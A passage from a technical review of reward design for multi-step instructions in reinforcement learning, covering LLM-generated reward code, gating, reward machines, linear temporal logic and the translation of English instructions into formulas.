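Text2Reward's code for picking up a cube and moving it to a goal shows two ways of combining steps. The zero-shot program added a term for the gripper's distance to the cube, a term for the cube's distance to the goal and a bonus for grasping, so a robot could earn reward by pushing the cube along the table. The few-shot program rewarded bringing the cube closer to the goal only while the gripper held it, a condition called a gate. The zero-shot prompt also recommended rewards in stages, but GPT-4 often added the terms anyway. Xie and colleagues expected later models to do better.

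They also removed every if-statement from the expert-written rewards for six tasks, leaving plain sums. Agents trained on these sums did about as well as those trained on zero-shot rewards on three short tasks, but failed on the three harder tasks. The change probably also removed bonuses for success, so this experiment supports staged rewards in general but does not isolate the effect of order.

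The instruction "open the drawer, then put the cube in it" shows what a gate changes. Let `opening` run from 0 for a closed drawer to 1 for a fully open one. Let `cube` be 1 minus the cube's distance from the middle of the drawer, divided by that distance at the start. The plain sum is:

```
reward = opening + cube
```

The gated version is:

```
if opening < 0.9:
    reward = opening
else:
    reward = 1 + cube
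```

Suppose the cube starts 50 cm in front of the middle of the closed drawer, and the drawer slides out by 20 cm. The drawer's front is 10 cm from its middle, so when the cube is pressed against the closed front, `cube` is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Pulling the drawer out also brings its middle closer to the cube, which raises `cube` slightly.

| Situation | `opening` | `cube` | Plain sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
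| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cube pressed against the closed drawer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Drawer a quarter open, cube untouched | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Drawer fully open, cube untouched | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cube in the open drawer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The plain sum still gives the highest reward for the finished task, but an agent can get stuck before finishing. Pressing the cube against the drawer gives more reward than starting to open it. A robot with one gripper must then put the cube down to reach the handle. If the cube goes back to its starting point, the sum does not exceed 0.8 again until the drawer is 57% open.

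The gated version also needs the 1 in its second branch. Without it, the reward would fall from about 0.9 to 0.36 as the drawer passed the threshold, and the agent would learn to stop just short of it. The expert-written reward for opening a cabinet drawer, which Xie and colleagues reprint, avoids a similar drop. It gives up to 1.5 for how fast the drawer is opening and replaces that term with a constant once the drawer is open.

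Gating doesn't prevent stalling, because both versions give reward at every step. If the episode ends on success, an agent can collect more reward by holding the cube just above the open drawer than by letting go. Using the score as a potential removes this incentive, because the agent is then rewarded only for changes in the score.

In two demonstrations from 2023, the order of steps came from outside the reward code. Yu and colleagues got a simulated hand to put an apple in a drawer by giving it one command after another, since their design did not support rewards that vary over time. For Eureka's best-known result, a simulated hand that spins a pen, Ma and colleagues first trained the hand to turn the pen to random target positions, then used the same reward code with a predefined sequence of targets.

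### When the gate needs a stored flag

The program's check on the drawer needs no memory of earlier steps, because the state includes the drawer's position and the cube can't enter a closed drawer. This is still true if the instruction adds "then close the drawer", because the state also shows whether the cube is inside. The program only has to check the cube's position before the drawer's.

But consider "open the drawer, close it again, then put the cube on top". After the second step the scene looks just as it did at the start, so the program has to store what has happened:

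```
at the start of each episode:
    opened = False
    closed_again = False

at every step:
    if opening > 0.9:
        opened = True
    if opened and opening < 0.1:
        closed_again = True

    if not opened:
        reward = opening
    elif not closed_again:
        reward = 2 - opening
    else:
        reward = 2 + cube_on_top
```

Here `cube_on_top` is a progress score from 0 to 1. Even this program does not fully enforce the order. If the robot puts the cube on top first and then opens and closes the drawer, the last branch immediately gives the full reward. The flags control when the program rewards the cube's placement, but do not record when the cube was placed there. To enforce the order, the program would also have to check that the cube was somewhere else when `closed_again` became true.

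Reward code can store such values. The expert-written reward function for turning a tap stores the angle from the previous step so that it can reward movement in the right direction. However, Text2Reward's prompt specifies a function that returns only the reward. If that function stores a flag, the agent does not see it, but the policy needs the flag too, as in the three-cell example. A later method, ARM-FM, instead uses code only to check which facts hold and tracks the order of steps with an automaton.

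### Rewards made of separate modules

Much of the newer work splits a reward into terms that can be improved separately. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) has a language model write several versions of each term and rewrite the terms whose versions disagree most. An optimiser then tunes the numbers in each term separately, and the final reward is a weighted sum of the terms. The average score on nine robot environments was 5.62, compared with 2.78 for Text2Reward and 2.66 for Eureka, on a scale where sparse rewards score 0 and expert-written rewards score 1. On 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, the success rate was 65.63%, compared with 56.87% for Text2Reward.

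Mo's worked example is a walking robot, with reward terms for speed, stability and smoothness. The robot needs all three at once, so adding the terms makes sense. Tuning each term separately suits a sequence of steps less well. If an optimiser tuned only the `cube` term in the drawer example, pressing the cube against the closed drawer would score highly. Mo did not test whether agents follow a required order.

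*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of named reward modules from one round to the next. This addresses a weakness of Eureka, where rewriting the whole function can lose a good term. The language model can add, delete or revise single modules, and the system returns to the previous pool if a round makes the results much worse. Each module's weight combines the language model's suggestion with the correlation between that module's reward and the agent's performance over training.

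With about the same training budget for each method, MLREF averaged a normalised score of 3.288 on seven tasks, 25.2% above the best earlier method. On ten tasks for two robot hands, it averaged 0.708, against 0.664 for Eureka, but came first on only two of the tasks. Results were mixed on the tasks most like the drawer example. In block stacking, MLREF scored 0.313 and the next best method 0.139, though MLREF's results varied widely between runs. In grasping and placing an object, MLREF scored 0.475 and Eureka 0.710.

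Performance also depended heavily on the choice of language model. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF's average on three tasks fell to 40.9% of its usual level. Removing any one of the framework's mechanisms hurt performance less.

A module can contain a gate, because the model writes the module's code freely. But in MLREF's formula each module depends only on the current state and action, so there is no place for a flag. The correlations compare whole training runs, so they cannot show whether a module gave reward at the wrong moment within an episode. Liu and colleagues did not test the order of steps either.

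### Stages and progress scores

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the steps explicit. GPT-4o writes a list of subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and two functions. Ψ(s) identifies the current subtask from the state. Φ(s) adds the number of finished subtasks to the fraction of the current one that is complete. The reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a bonus for success. The policy also receives a vector encoding the current subtask's description.

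Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated manipulation tasks. On two of the harder ones, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. Without the subtask descriptions, agents learned more slowly.

The order of the subtasks is built into Ψ, which checks them one after another in a chain of if-statements. That would work for putting a cube in a drawer, but not for opening a drawer and closing it again, because the closed drawer at the end would count as the start of the task. The subtask vector does not solve this, since the program computes it from the same state. The experiments did not test order separately from success, and in a task such as carrying an object to a goal, the robot must grasp the object first anyway.

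In one ablation, the agent received Φ itself at every step instead of the change in Φ. Its reward kept rising during training, but its success rate rose and then fell. Zhang and colleagues explain that some failed attempts earned high rewards, which would happen if the agent stalled.

Their example program for picking up and placing an object suggests another possible cause. While the object is on its way to the goal, Φ is 3 minus the ratio of the object's distance from the goal to its distance from its original position. Φ is far below zero just after the robot lifts the object, and it passes 2 only when the object is nearer to the goal than to its original position. It then rises towards 3, but when the object arrives, the program sets Φ to 1. An agent that received Φ as its reward at every step would therefore earn much more by stopping just short of the goal. With the potential-based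 reward, if Φ falls from 2.8 to 1 on the step that completes the task, the agent loses about 1.8 in reward on that step, before the success bonus.

The same program has two more mistakes:

- To score the approach, it compares the gripper's distance from the object's current position with its distance from the object's original position. The two are equal until the object moves, so the approach earns nothing until the gripper crosses a fixed distance threshold.
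- The score for grasping rises with the height of the gripper, whether or not the gripper holds anything.

The program runs despite these mistakes, and its subtasks are in a sensible order. Even with potential-based shaping, these errors can slow learning.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes two other systems that divide the task in similar ways. In ProgressCounts, the model writes a progress function using a small library of functions supplied by the user. VLM-CaR uses images of the start and the goal to write a program for each subtask in a sequence.

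### What the search selects for

Eureka and MLREF keep the reward programs that produce the fittest agents, so the fitness function has to check the order of steps if the order matters. For the drawer task, checking that the cube ends up inside is enough. For "press the red button, then the blue one", a fitness function that only checks whether the robot pressed both buttons gives the reverse order the same score. The search may keep a program that teaches the wrong order because that order is easier to learn.

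A success rate can also fail to show that a step is missing. In Text2Reward, one generated reward for opening a cabinet door left out the expert's last stage, steadying the door. Agents trained with the generated reward learned faster but, as Xie and colleagues note, finished the task in a slightly different way. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that Eureka's agents often reach the goal without following the instruction closely.

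A person watching the robot can notice such omissions. In Text2Reward's stacking task, the robot had to place cube A on cube B and let go. The first program gave a reward of up to 3 per step for holding the cube in place and 5 for a successful release. A clumsy release could reduce the reward to at most 1, and the robot never let go. Someone typed "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B", and the model added a reward for letting go. After a second comment asking for a denser reward, the few-shot version's success rate had risen from 0 to almost 100%.

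Ma and colleagues also taught a simulated humanoid to run by replacing Eureka's fitness function with written feedback. Most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred the resulting gait to the one from the original search, although it was slightly slower.

Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt needs no hand-written fitness function. Language models write both the reward programs and the performance measures, using only text descriptions of the system and the task. LEARN-Opt matched or outperformed Eureka in their experiments, but the average reward program failed, so they had to run the search several times to find good ones. If the order of steps matters, the models have to express it correctly in the performance measures as well as in the reward.

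## How can a reward keep track of order?

Reward code can enforce an order, but someone has to write new flags and checks for every instruction. A more general solution is to keep the memory separate from the rest of the reward. The simplest such memory is a pointer, a number that marks the agent's place in a list of steps.

### A pointer through a list

Kaplan and colleagues' Atari agent and the reward models that Huang and colleagues tested both used a pointer. With a pointer, the agent earns nothing for completing a later step early. For "go to A, then B" in the three-cell world, the pointer serves the same purpose as the extra bit.

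However, a list has to put all the steps in one fixed order. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a Minecraft-like grid world whose designers had described each task as a sequence of subgoals. To make a bridge, the agent had to get iron, get wood and use a factory. With a pointer, an agent standing beside a tree would have to fetch the iron before its wood counted. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to let the agent get the iron and wood in either order.

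A list cannot express a choice either, such as "take the red key or the blue key". It cannot express a prohibition, because touching the skull leaves the pointer where it was. It also ends, so it cannot describe a patrol that cycles through A, B, C and D for as long as the agent runs.

A pointer also imposes one meaning of "then", even if nobody chose it. If the agent does B before A, the early B doesn't count, and the agent must still do A and then B again. This is sensible for "go to the bank, then the shop", since visiting the shop early does no harm. But under "switch off the power, then touch the wire", an agent that touches the live wire first should fail, and the pointer still lets it complete the task by doing both steps in order afterwards.

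### Three readings of "then"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express these differences exactly. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, present logical specifications of this kind as a more intuitive alternative to hand-designed rewards. An LTL formula combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators for time:

- X p means that p is true at the next step.
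- F p means that p is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G p means that p is true now and at every later step ("always").
- p U q means that q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that ("until").

The labelling function outputs which propositions are true at each step, and the resulting sequence either satisfies the formula or does not. Here are three ways to write "A then B", where a means doing A and b means doing B. No other events happen after those listed in each row.

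| Events | F(a ∧ F b) | F(a ∧ X F b) | (¬b U a) ∧ F b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes | yes | yes |
| b, a | no | no | no |
| b, a, b | yes | yes | no |
| a and b on the same step | yes | no | yes |

F(a ∧ F b) requires a B at the same time as some A or after it. Adding X requires the B to come at least one step later. A pointer that moves at most one place per step enforces the same rule. The formula with U forbids any B before the first A, so an agent that touches the live wire still violates it even if the agent then switches off the power and touches the wire again.

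Toro Icarte and colleagues also use a stricter meaning of "then". In their water world, the agent steers a white ball among moving coloured balls. It may touch other colours along the way in the task "red then green", but not in "red strict-then green". In ordinary English, all these tasks would be described with "then", so whoever translates the sentence has to choose which meaning to use.

For "take the key, then open the door, and never touch the skull", let k mean that the agent takes the key on this step, d that the door opens, and x that the agent touches the skull. A strict reading is

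(¬d U (k ∧ ¬d)) ∧ (¬x U (d ∧ ¬x)).

The left half rules out opening the door before the agent has taken the key. The right half requires the door to open eventually and forbids touching the skull until it does. "Never touch the skull" literally translates to G ¬x, but no finite trajectory can confirm that formula, because the agent might still touch the skull later. If the episode ends when the door opens, forbidding contact until then is enough.

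### A reward machine for the key and the door

A formula defines success, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute it with a reward machine, written ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is a set of states that end the task (not the operator "eventually"). The function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and returns the next machine state. In the simple version, δᵣ takes the same inputs and returns the reward as a number. In the general version, it returns a reward function for the current stage, which could include a penalty for using too much force.

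The machine for the key and the door has four states. In the table, u_A is the accepting state and u_R is the rejecting state, as in Parac and Ardon.

| Machine state | True on this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key yet) | x or d | u_R | 0 |
| u₀ | k, but not x or d | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (key taken) | x | u_R | 0 |
| u₁ | d, but not x | u_A | 1 |

In every other case the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. One successful and one failed episode might go as follows.

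| Step | Success | State and reward | Failure | State and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climbs down the ladder | u₀, 0 | Climbs down the ladder | u₀, 0 |
| 2 | Takes the key | u₁, 0 | Takes the key | u₁, 0 |
| 3 | Jumps over the skull | u₁, 0 | Brushes the skull | u_R, 0 |
| 4 | Opens the door | u_A, 1 | The episode is over | |

Small changes to the machine produce other readings of the instruction. If opening the door early left the machine in u₀ instead of moving it to u_R, the agent could close the door, take the key and try again. A designer could also add a reward of 0.1 for the move from u₀ to u₁. The agent could not collect this reward twice by dropping the key and picking it up again, because this machine never returns to u₀.

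Reward machines can also express choices and loops, which a list cannot. Two arrows out of one state give a choice, and an arrow back to an earlier state gives a loop. For the bridge, the machine needs states for "nothing yet", "iron only", "wood only", "both" and "finished". In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) propose reward machines as a common form for rewards and show how to translate LTL and other formal languages into them automatically.

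### Why the pair of states is enough

Adding the machine state u to the environment state s makes the reward Markovian, as the two extra bits did for the same instruction. The reward for opening the door is 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀. The next pair (s′, u′) also depends only on the current pair (s, u) and the action a, because the environment determines s′ from s and a, and the machine determines u′ from u and the propositions true on that move. The pairs therefore form an ordinary Markov decision process. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected return in this process as in the original task with the reward machine.

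The policy also needs u as an input. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an experiment in which one agent learned up to ten grid-world tasks at once. Each machine state had a short description, such as "pick up a blue key", and an embedding of that text was passed to the policy. Without the embedding, the agent struggled even with the machine's rewards, because it did not know which subgoal was active. When it had the embedding but not the rewards, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. Only the agent with both still performed well on ten tasks.

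### Learning from steps the agent has not reached

Standard learning algorithms work on the pairs without modification. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair (s, u). After each move it shifts that estimate towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the move ends the task, the target is just r.

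An agent that knows the reward machine can learn more from each move. Suppose it opens the unlocked door before taking the key. The machine moves to u_R, and with ordinary Q-learning the agent learns only that opening the door without the key earns nothing. But the same move in u₁ would have led to u_A and earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), computes what the move would have led to and earned in every machine state, and the agent learns from all of these outcomes. It can therefore learn how to open the door even if it has never taken the key.

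With tabular Q-learning, CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. In two grid worlds, CRM clearly outperformed ordinary Q-learning on the pairs. A simulated two-legged robot also had to run back and forth between two points. With CRM, the robot completed about nine laps per episode, while the same algorithm without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps.

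CRM relies on a move having the same effect in the environment whatever the machine state. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, describe a task in which this fails because an agent collects boxes from a grid and each box disappears once collected. If the agent later crosses the empty cell, CRM would record that visiting it collects nothing, even for the machine state in which the box is still there. To avoid this error, CRM has to leave out the machine states that no longer fit the environment, so the agent learns less from each move as the task goes on.

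Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each move between machine states and a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills. It often learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse solutions, because each skill is trained to finish its own step as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. When the task was to bring coffee to an office, the agent went to the nearest coffee machine even if another one made the whole trip shorter. The running robot reached each point at full speed, overshot, and completed only about six laps. The reward machine still enforced the right order in both tasks.

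### Rewards for moving through the machine

The key-and-door machine gives no reward until the door opens, so its reward is still sparse. Camacho and colleagues' remedy is to compute a potential from the machine itself. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any transition and it always succeeds. The value of a machine state is then

v(u) = max [r + γv(u′)],

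where the maximum is over the transitions out of u. Repeated updates of this formula, known as value iteration, find the values. With γ = 0.9, v(u₁) is 1 and v(u₀) is 0.9. Both end states have a value of 0.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use Φ = −v as the potential. Parac and Ardon use a positive sign and a smaller discount factor for the machine than for the environment, since one machine transition can take many steps. They also multiply the reward by the machine's discount factor. Their full potential includes an estimate of how close the agent is to the next transition. The table omits this estimate and shows only the shaping reward, with a machine discount factor of 0.9 throughout.

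| Move | Φ = −v, γ = 0.9 | Φ = v, γ = 0.9 | Parac and Ardon's values, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without the key | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.008 |
| Take the key | 0 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Wait with the key | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.009 |
| Touch the skull with the key | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Open the door with the key | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Opening the door also earns the task reward of 1. All three potentials preserve the best policy, but they guide an untrained agent very differently. With Φ = −v, touching the skull earns 1, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out for an equivalent example. Taking the key earns less on that step than waiting. This resembles the lava example, in which dying earned a positive shaping reward. With Parac and Ardon's values, taking the key earns a small reward and touching the skull incurs a penalty of 0.90.

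In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, shaping with Φ = −v helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds but lowered performance in the water world. A potential based only on the machine state also has the same value everywhere in the room until the agent takes the key, so it cannot guide the agent towards the key.

### How quickly the machine grows

For n subgoals in a fixed order, a machine needs n + 1 states, enough to count the completed subgoals. If the agent can complete them in any order, the machine needs 2ⁿ states, one for each set of completed subgoals. No two of these sets can share a state. Suppose "iron only" and "wood only" did. If the agent then got wood, the machine would end up in the same state whether the agent had both materials or only wood.

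| Subgoals | States, fixed order | States, any order | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 120 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

Giving the agent more freedom makes the task harder to represent, whereas a prohibition adds only one failure state. A program can describe 1,024 states with ten true-or-false flags, but a method that learns separately for each state has far more to learn. CRM also updates once per machine state after every move, so it takes longer to run as the machine gains states. In Levina and colleagues' box-collecting task, ordinary reward machines for more than five boxes did not fit in memory.

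Levina and colleagues avoid much of this growth by learning one skill per subgoal instead of one per machine state, so the number of skills grows only linearly with the number of subgoals. For each set of remaining subgoals, the agent estimates how many steps it would need to finish the whole task if it pursued each subgoal next, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. The table of estimates can still become large. To avoid the hierarchical method's short-sightedness, the agent receives a smaller reward when it completes a subgoal quickly in a way that lengthens the whole episode.

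With eight boxes, this method found an optimal policy and the hierarchical method failed, although the hierarchical method had converged fastest with two boxes. When the running robot had to reach four points in any order, only this method succeeded. Without the adjustment for episode length, the robot ran to the leftmost point without slowing down and took longer overall.

### Goals that a finite machine or a discounted reward can miss

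A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can only count up to a fixed number. The instruction "Put back as many cups as you took out" requires a separate state for each possible number of missing cups. Eleven states can track up to ten missing cups, but no finite machine works for every number. Motif's reward, which shrinks each time a message repeats, needs a similar counter. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that such tasks require external memory.

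Discounting causes a different problem because it rewards speed. An LTL formula is either satisfied or not, so the natural aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Suppose a safe route reaches the door in 100 steps and always succeeds, while a short cut past the skull takes 20 steps and succeeds 80% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the short cut is worth 0.8 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.65, so the agent learns to take the short cut. It prefers the safe route only if γ is above about 0.997, and that threshold depends on the lengths and risks of the routes, which the agent does not know in advance. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, note that more elaborate objectives can correct this bias.

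No algorithm can learn every LTL goal with a guarantee on the number of trials. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. Alur and colleagues proved a similar impossibility result for safety goals such as "never touch the skull".

Suppose the agent must avoid a skull and choose one of two rooms to stay in forever. One room is perfectly safe, and in the other the skull appears with probability one in a million at each step. If the agent stays in the second room forever, it is certain to meet the skull. But if it tests that room for 10,000 steps, it has a 99% chance of seeing no skull. More tests don't solve the problem, because the probability could be even smaller. If the task ended after 500 steps, however, choosing the wrong room would reduce the chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage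 points.

"Eventually open the door" is also outside the class with guarantees unless it has a deadline. The results mean that no algorithm is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for such tasks after a fixed number of trials without some knowledge of the environment, such as how small its probabilities can be. Agents may still learn these tasks in practice. CRM's convergence proof is consistent with the results because it concerns the discounted reward and sets no limit on the number of trials.

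### Policies that take the formula as input

A policy for one reward machine is of little use for a different instruction, because the machine states have new meanings. Since 2018, researchers have trained single policies to follow many formulas, including some not used in training. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), one of the first steps, used a technique called progression to share experience between tasks.

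Progression rewrites the formula after each step so that it contains only what the agent still has to do. The key-and-door formula stays the same until something relevant happens. When the agent takes the key, the formula becomes ¬x U (d ∧ ¬x), "open the door without touching the skull first". Opening the door then turns it into "true", and touching the skull turns it into "false". These four formulas correspond exactly to the machine's four states, so the rewritten formula can serve as the memory.

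*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the current formula to the policy through a graph neural network, which processes it as a tree of operators and propositions. It generalised to new formulas in tests on sets of up to about 10³⁹ possible tasks. The agent earns its reward when the formula becomes "true". A goal such as G ¬x ("always avoid x") never becomes "true", so LTL2Action cannot learn tasks that go on forever.

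*DeepLTL* (2024) handles endless tasks with Büchi automata. A trajectory succeeds if it keeps returning to certain marked states of the automaton forever, rather than by reaching a final state. For "visit red, and from some point on stay in yellow", nothing in the environment shows when the second part begins, so the agent has a special action to declare that it has begun. After that, leaving yellow counts as failure.

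DeepLTL turns each route through the automaton into a sequence of things to reach and avoid. For the running example, the sequence is "reach k while avoiding d and x, then reach d while avoiding x". The policy takes the whole sequence as input. When there are several sequences, DeepLTL uses a learned value estimate to pick the most promising one. Its weakness is that it must build the entire automaton and list its routes before the agent can act.

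Abate and colleagues avoid this in SemLTL, which builds automaton states only when the agent reaches them. Each state has a label made of formulas that describe what remains to be done, and the policy receives numbers computed from that label. One of these, trueness, is the share of true-or-false combinations that would satisfy the formula if every part with a time operator were an independent variable. Trueness is 1/4 for "visit red, and eventually stay in yellow" and rises to 1/2 after the agent visits red, which gives the policy a signal that visiting red makes progress. The measure is crude, since the impossible task "visit red and never visit red" also scores 1/4. A second set of numbers indicates which propositions will matter after the next one.

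On a set of grid tasks with 1,072 automaton states on average, SemLTL succeeded 91% of the time and built fewer than seven states per episode. LTL2Action succeeded 12% of the time, and DeepLTL did not produce any action within ten minutes. On smaller tasks, where listing the routes is feasible, DeepLTL did about as well as SemLTL or slightly better.

### Looking past the next step

Some other methods give the policy only the current subgoal, which makes learning easier but has the same flaw as the hierarchical method. Abate and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Each of two rooms held a parcel, and one-way conveyor belts kept the robot from going back. An agent that knows only "fetch a parcel" has to guess which room to enter, so it succeeds at most half the time. SemLTL learned to choose the correct room, but without the numbers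 for later propositions its success rate also dropped to 50%.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces StructLTL, which instead gives the policy a sequence of short logical conditions, such as "in region B and not carrying a crate". An attention mechanism lets later conditions influence how the policy handles the current one. The researchers trained it on sequences of at most two steps and tested it on up to twelve. Success fell as the sequences grew, but it remained high and exceeded that of earlier methods.

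*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compares six methods using the same training code and ten training runs per method. The table gives the share of tasks that five of the methods completed. GenZ-LTL pursues one subgoal at a time, and in this version hand-written code reduces its observations to things to reach and things to avoid.

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
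|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not applicable |

GenZ-LTL's near-perfect scores come from tasks that seldom require planning ahead. In a version of the coloured zones where entering purple removes every green zone, an agent that needs to reach green later must avoid purple until then. GenZ-LTL completed 70% of tasks in this version, compared with 93% for StructLTL and 84% for DeepLTL. SemLTL reached only 68% even though its input describes the whole task, which suggests that information about later steps helps only if the policy learns to use it.

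All the methods without hand-written observation code also got worse as the number of propositions grew. StructLTL declined the least, but its performance on the robot arm still fell sharply with more than nine propositions. This is a serious limit for household instructions, which could mention hundreds of objects and places.

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier et al., 2026) addresses part of this problem by giving propositions parameters. Instead of learning a separate symbol for every location, the policy receives the coordinates in "the gripper is at (x, y, z)" as numbers. PlatoLTL also adds a potential based on rough measures of distance to the current subgoal, which guides the policy toward that subgoal in a way that a potential based only on the machine state does not.

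That potential has to reflect an order that is not in the formula. "Hold the cube and be at the target" is a single condition, but the robot has to grasp the cube first. A score based on whichever half is further from completion leads the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. Cloete and colleagues therefore mark "holding the cube" as persistent, because it stays true while the robot moves. The potential rewards progress only on the persistent parts until they are true, and then on the rest. This works like the gate in the drawer program but does not change the best policy.

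With this shaping, a robot arm's success rate on cube-moving tasks rose from almost zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%. The shaping made little difference in two simpler navigation environments, where agents found the subgoals without it.

All the methods compared in *Jaxolotl* rely on an accurate labelling function that reads the simulator's internal state. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) does not assume such a function. It trains the policy together with a network that learns to recognise the propositions from raw observations.

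## How reliably can a sentence be turned into a reward machine?

An agent can satisfy a formula perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the formula does not match the instruction. Most tests of the step from instruction to formula measure translation from English into LTL. They are also relevant to reward machines, because Camacho and colleagues' method converts LTL formulas into machines automatically, and a mistake in the formula carries over to the machine.

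### From trained parsers to language models

The first translation systems used hand-written rules and accepted only restricted English. Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network on sentences paired with formulas for robot navigation. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset has 11,153 different sentences but only 188 different formulas. A network can score well on such data by matching each sentence to a formula from its training data.

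Formulas are expensive to collect because annotators must know logic. Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020) trained instead on sentences paired with trajectories, and used progression to check whether a proposed formula fitted the trajectory. A trajectory is weaker evidence of a sentence's meaning than a formula is, because it can fit more than one meaning. For example, if the agent takes the key and then opens the door, the trajectory fits both "do both in this order" and "do both in any order".

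By 2023, researchers were using language models to translate sentences into temporal logic. In NL2TL, a language model first replaces each phrase that names an event with a placeholder, a step called lifting. "You have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2". A smaller fine-tuned model translates this into prop1 U prop2, and the original phrases then replace the placeholders. Lang2LTL also lifts phrases before translating. In nl2spec, a language model translates the sentence in parts, and the user can edit the partial translations.

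The last step, grounding, links each phrase to a proposition that the labelling function can check. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* that most earlier studies measured translation without grounding.

### Well-formed but wrong

Malformed formulas, such as one with a missing bracket, are the easiest mistakes to catch because a parser rejects them. GraFT, the system in the grammar-forced translation paper, prevents them by restricting the model at each step to symbols that the grammar allows. That leaves at most 20 options per step, compared with NL2TL's vocabulary of 32,182.

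*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates instructions without generating text. A classifier answers fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid and which place that is, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. This takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The system can produce only formulas that its questions cover. In one test set, these included 674 of the 678 reference formulas. One of the four it missed forbids being at a certain house while picking up a certain bottle.

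Correct syntax in a formula is weak evidence that its meaning is correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its system's outputs were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. About two thirds of the outputs would therefore have passed a parser and given the agent the wrong task.

### The wrong temporal relation

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) isolated mistakes in logic by using placeholders throughout, so the models did not have to identify any objects. The researchers generated 897 distinct formulas at random, turned them into English with fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the results. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of the sentences correctly with no examples in the prompt and 69.0% with a few. GPT-5.5 translated 62.8% and 66.8% correctly, respectively.

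Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. The size of the automaton needed to check the formula predicted failure best, while sentence length mattered little, so even a short sentence can be hard to translate if its automaton needs many states.

These scores probably understate performance on everyday instructions. The strict formula for the key, the door and the skull has 15 operators and propositions and no nested temporal operators. The benchmark's formulas have up to 80 operators and propositions, with temporal operators nested up to nine deep.

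Some reference formulas are also questionable. One example in the prompt pairs "if p holds, then from that point on q must always hold" with p → G q. This formula checks p only at the first step. If p first becomes true at step 5 and q is false from then on, the formula is still satisfied, although most people would say the rule was broken. The formula for the usual reading is G(p → G q).

Schön and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for two large models and two small translators that run locally.

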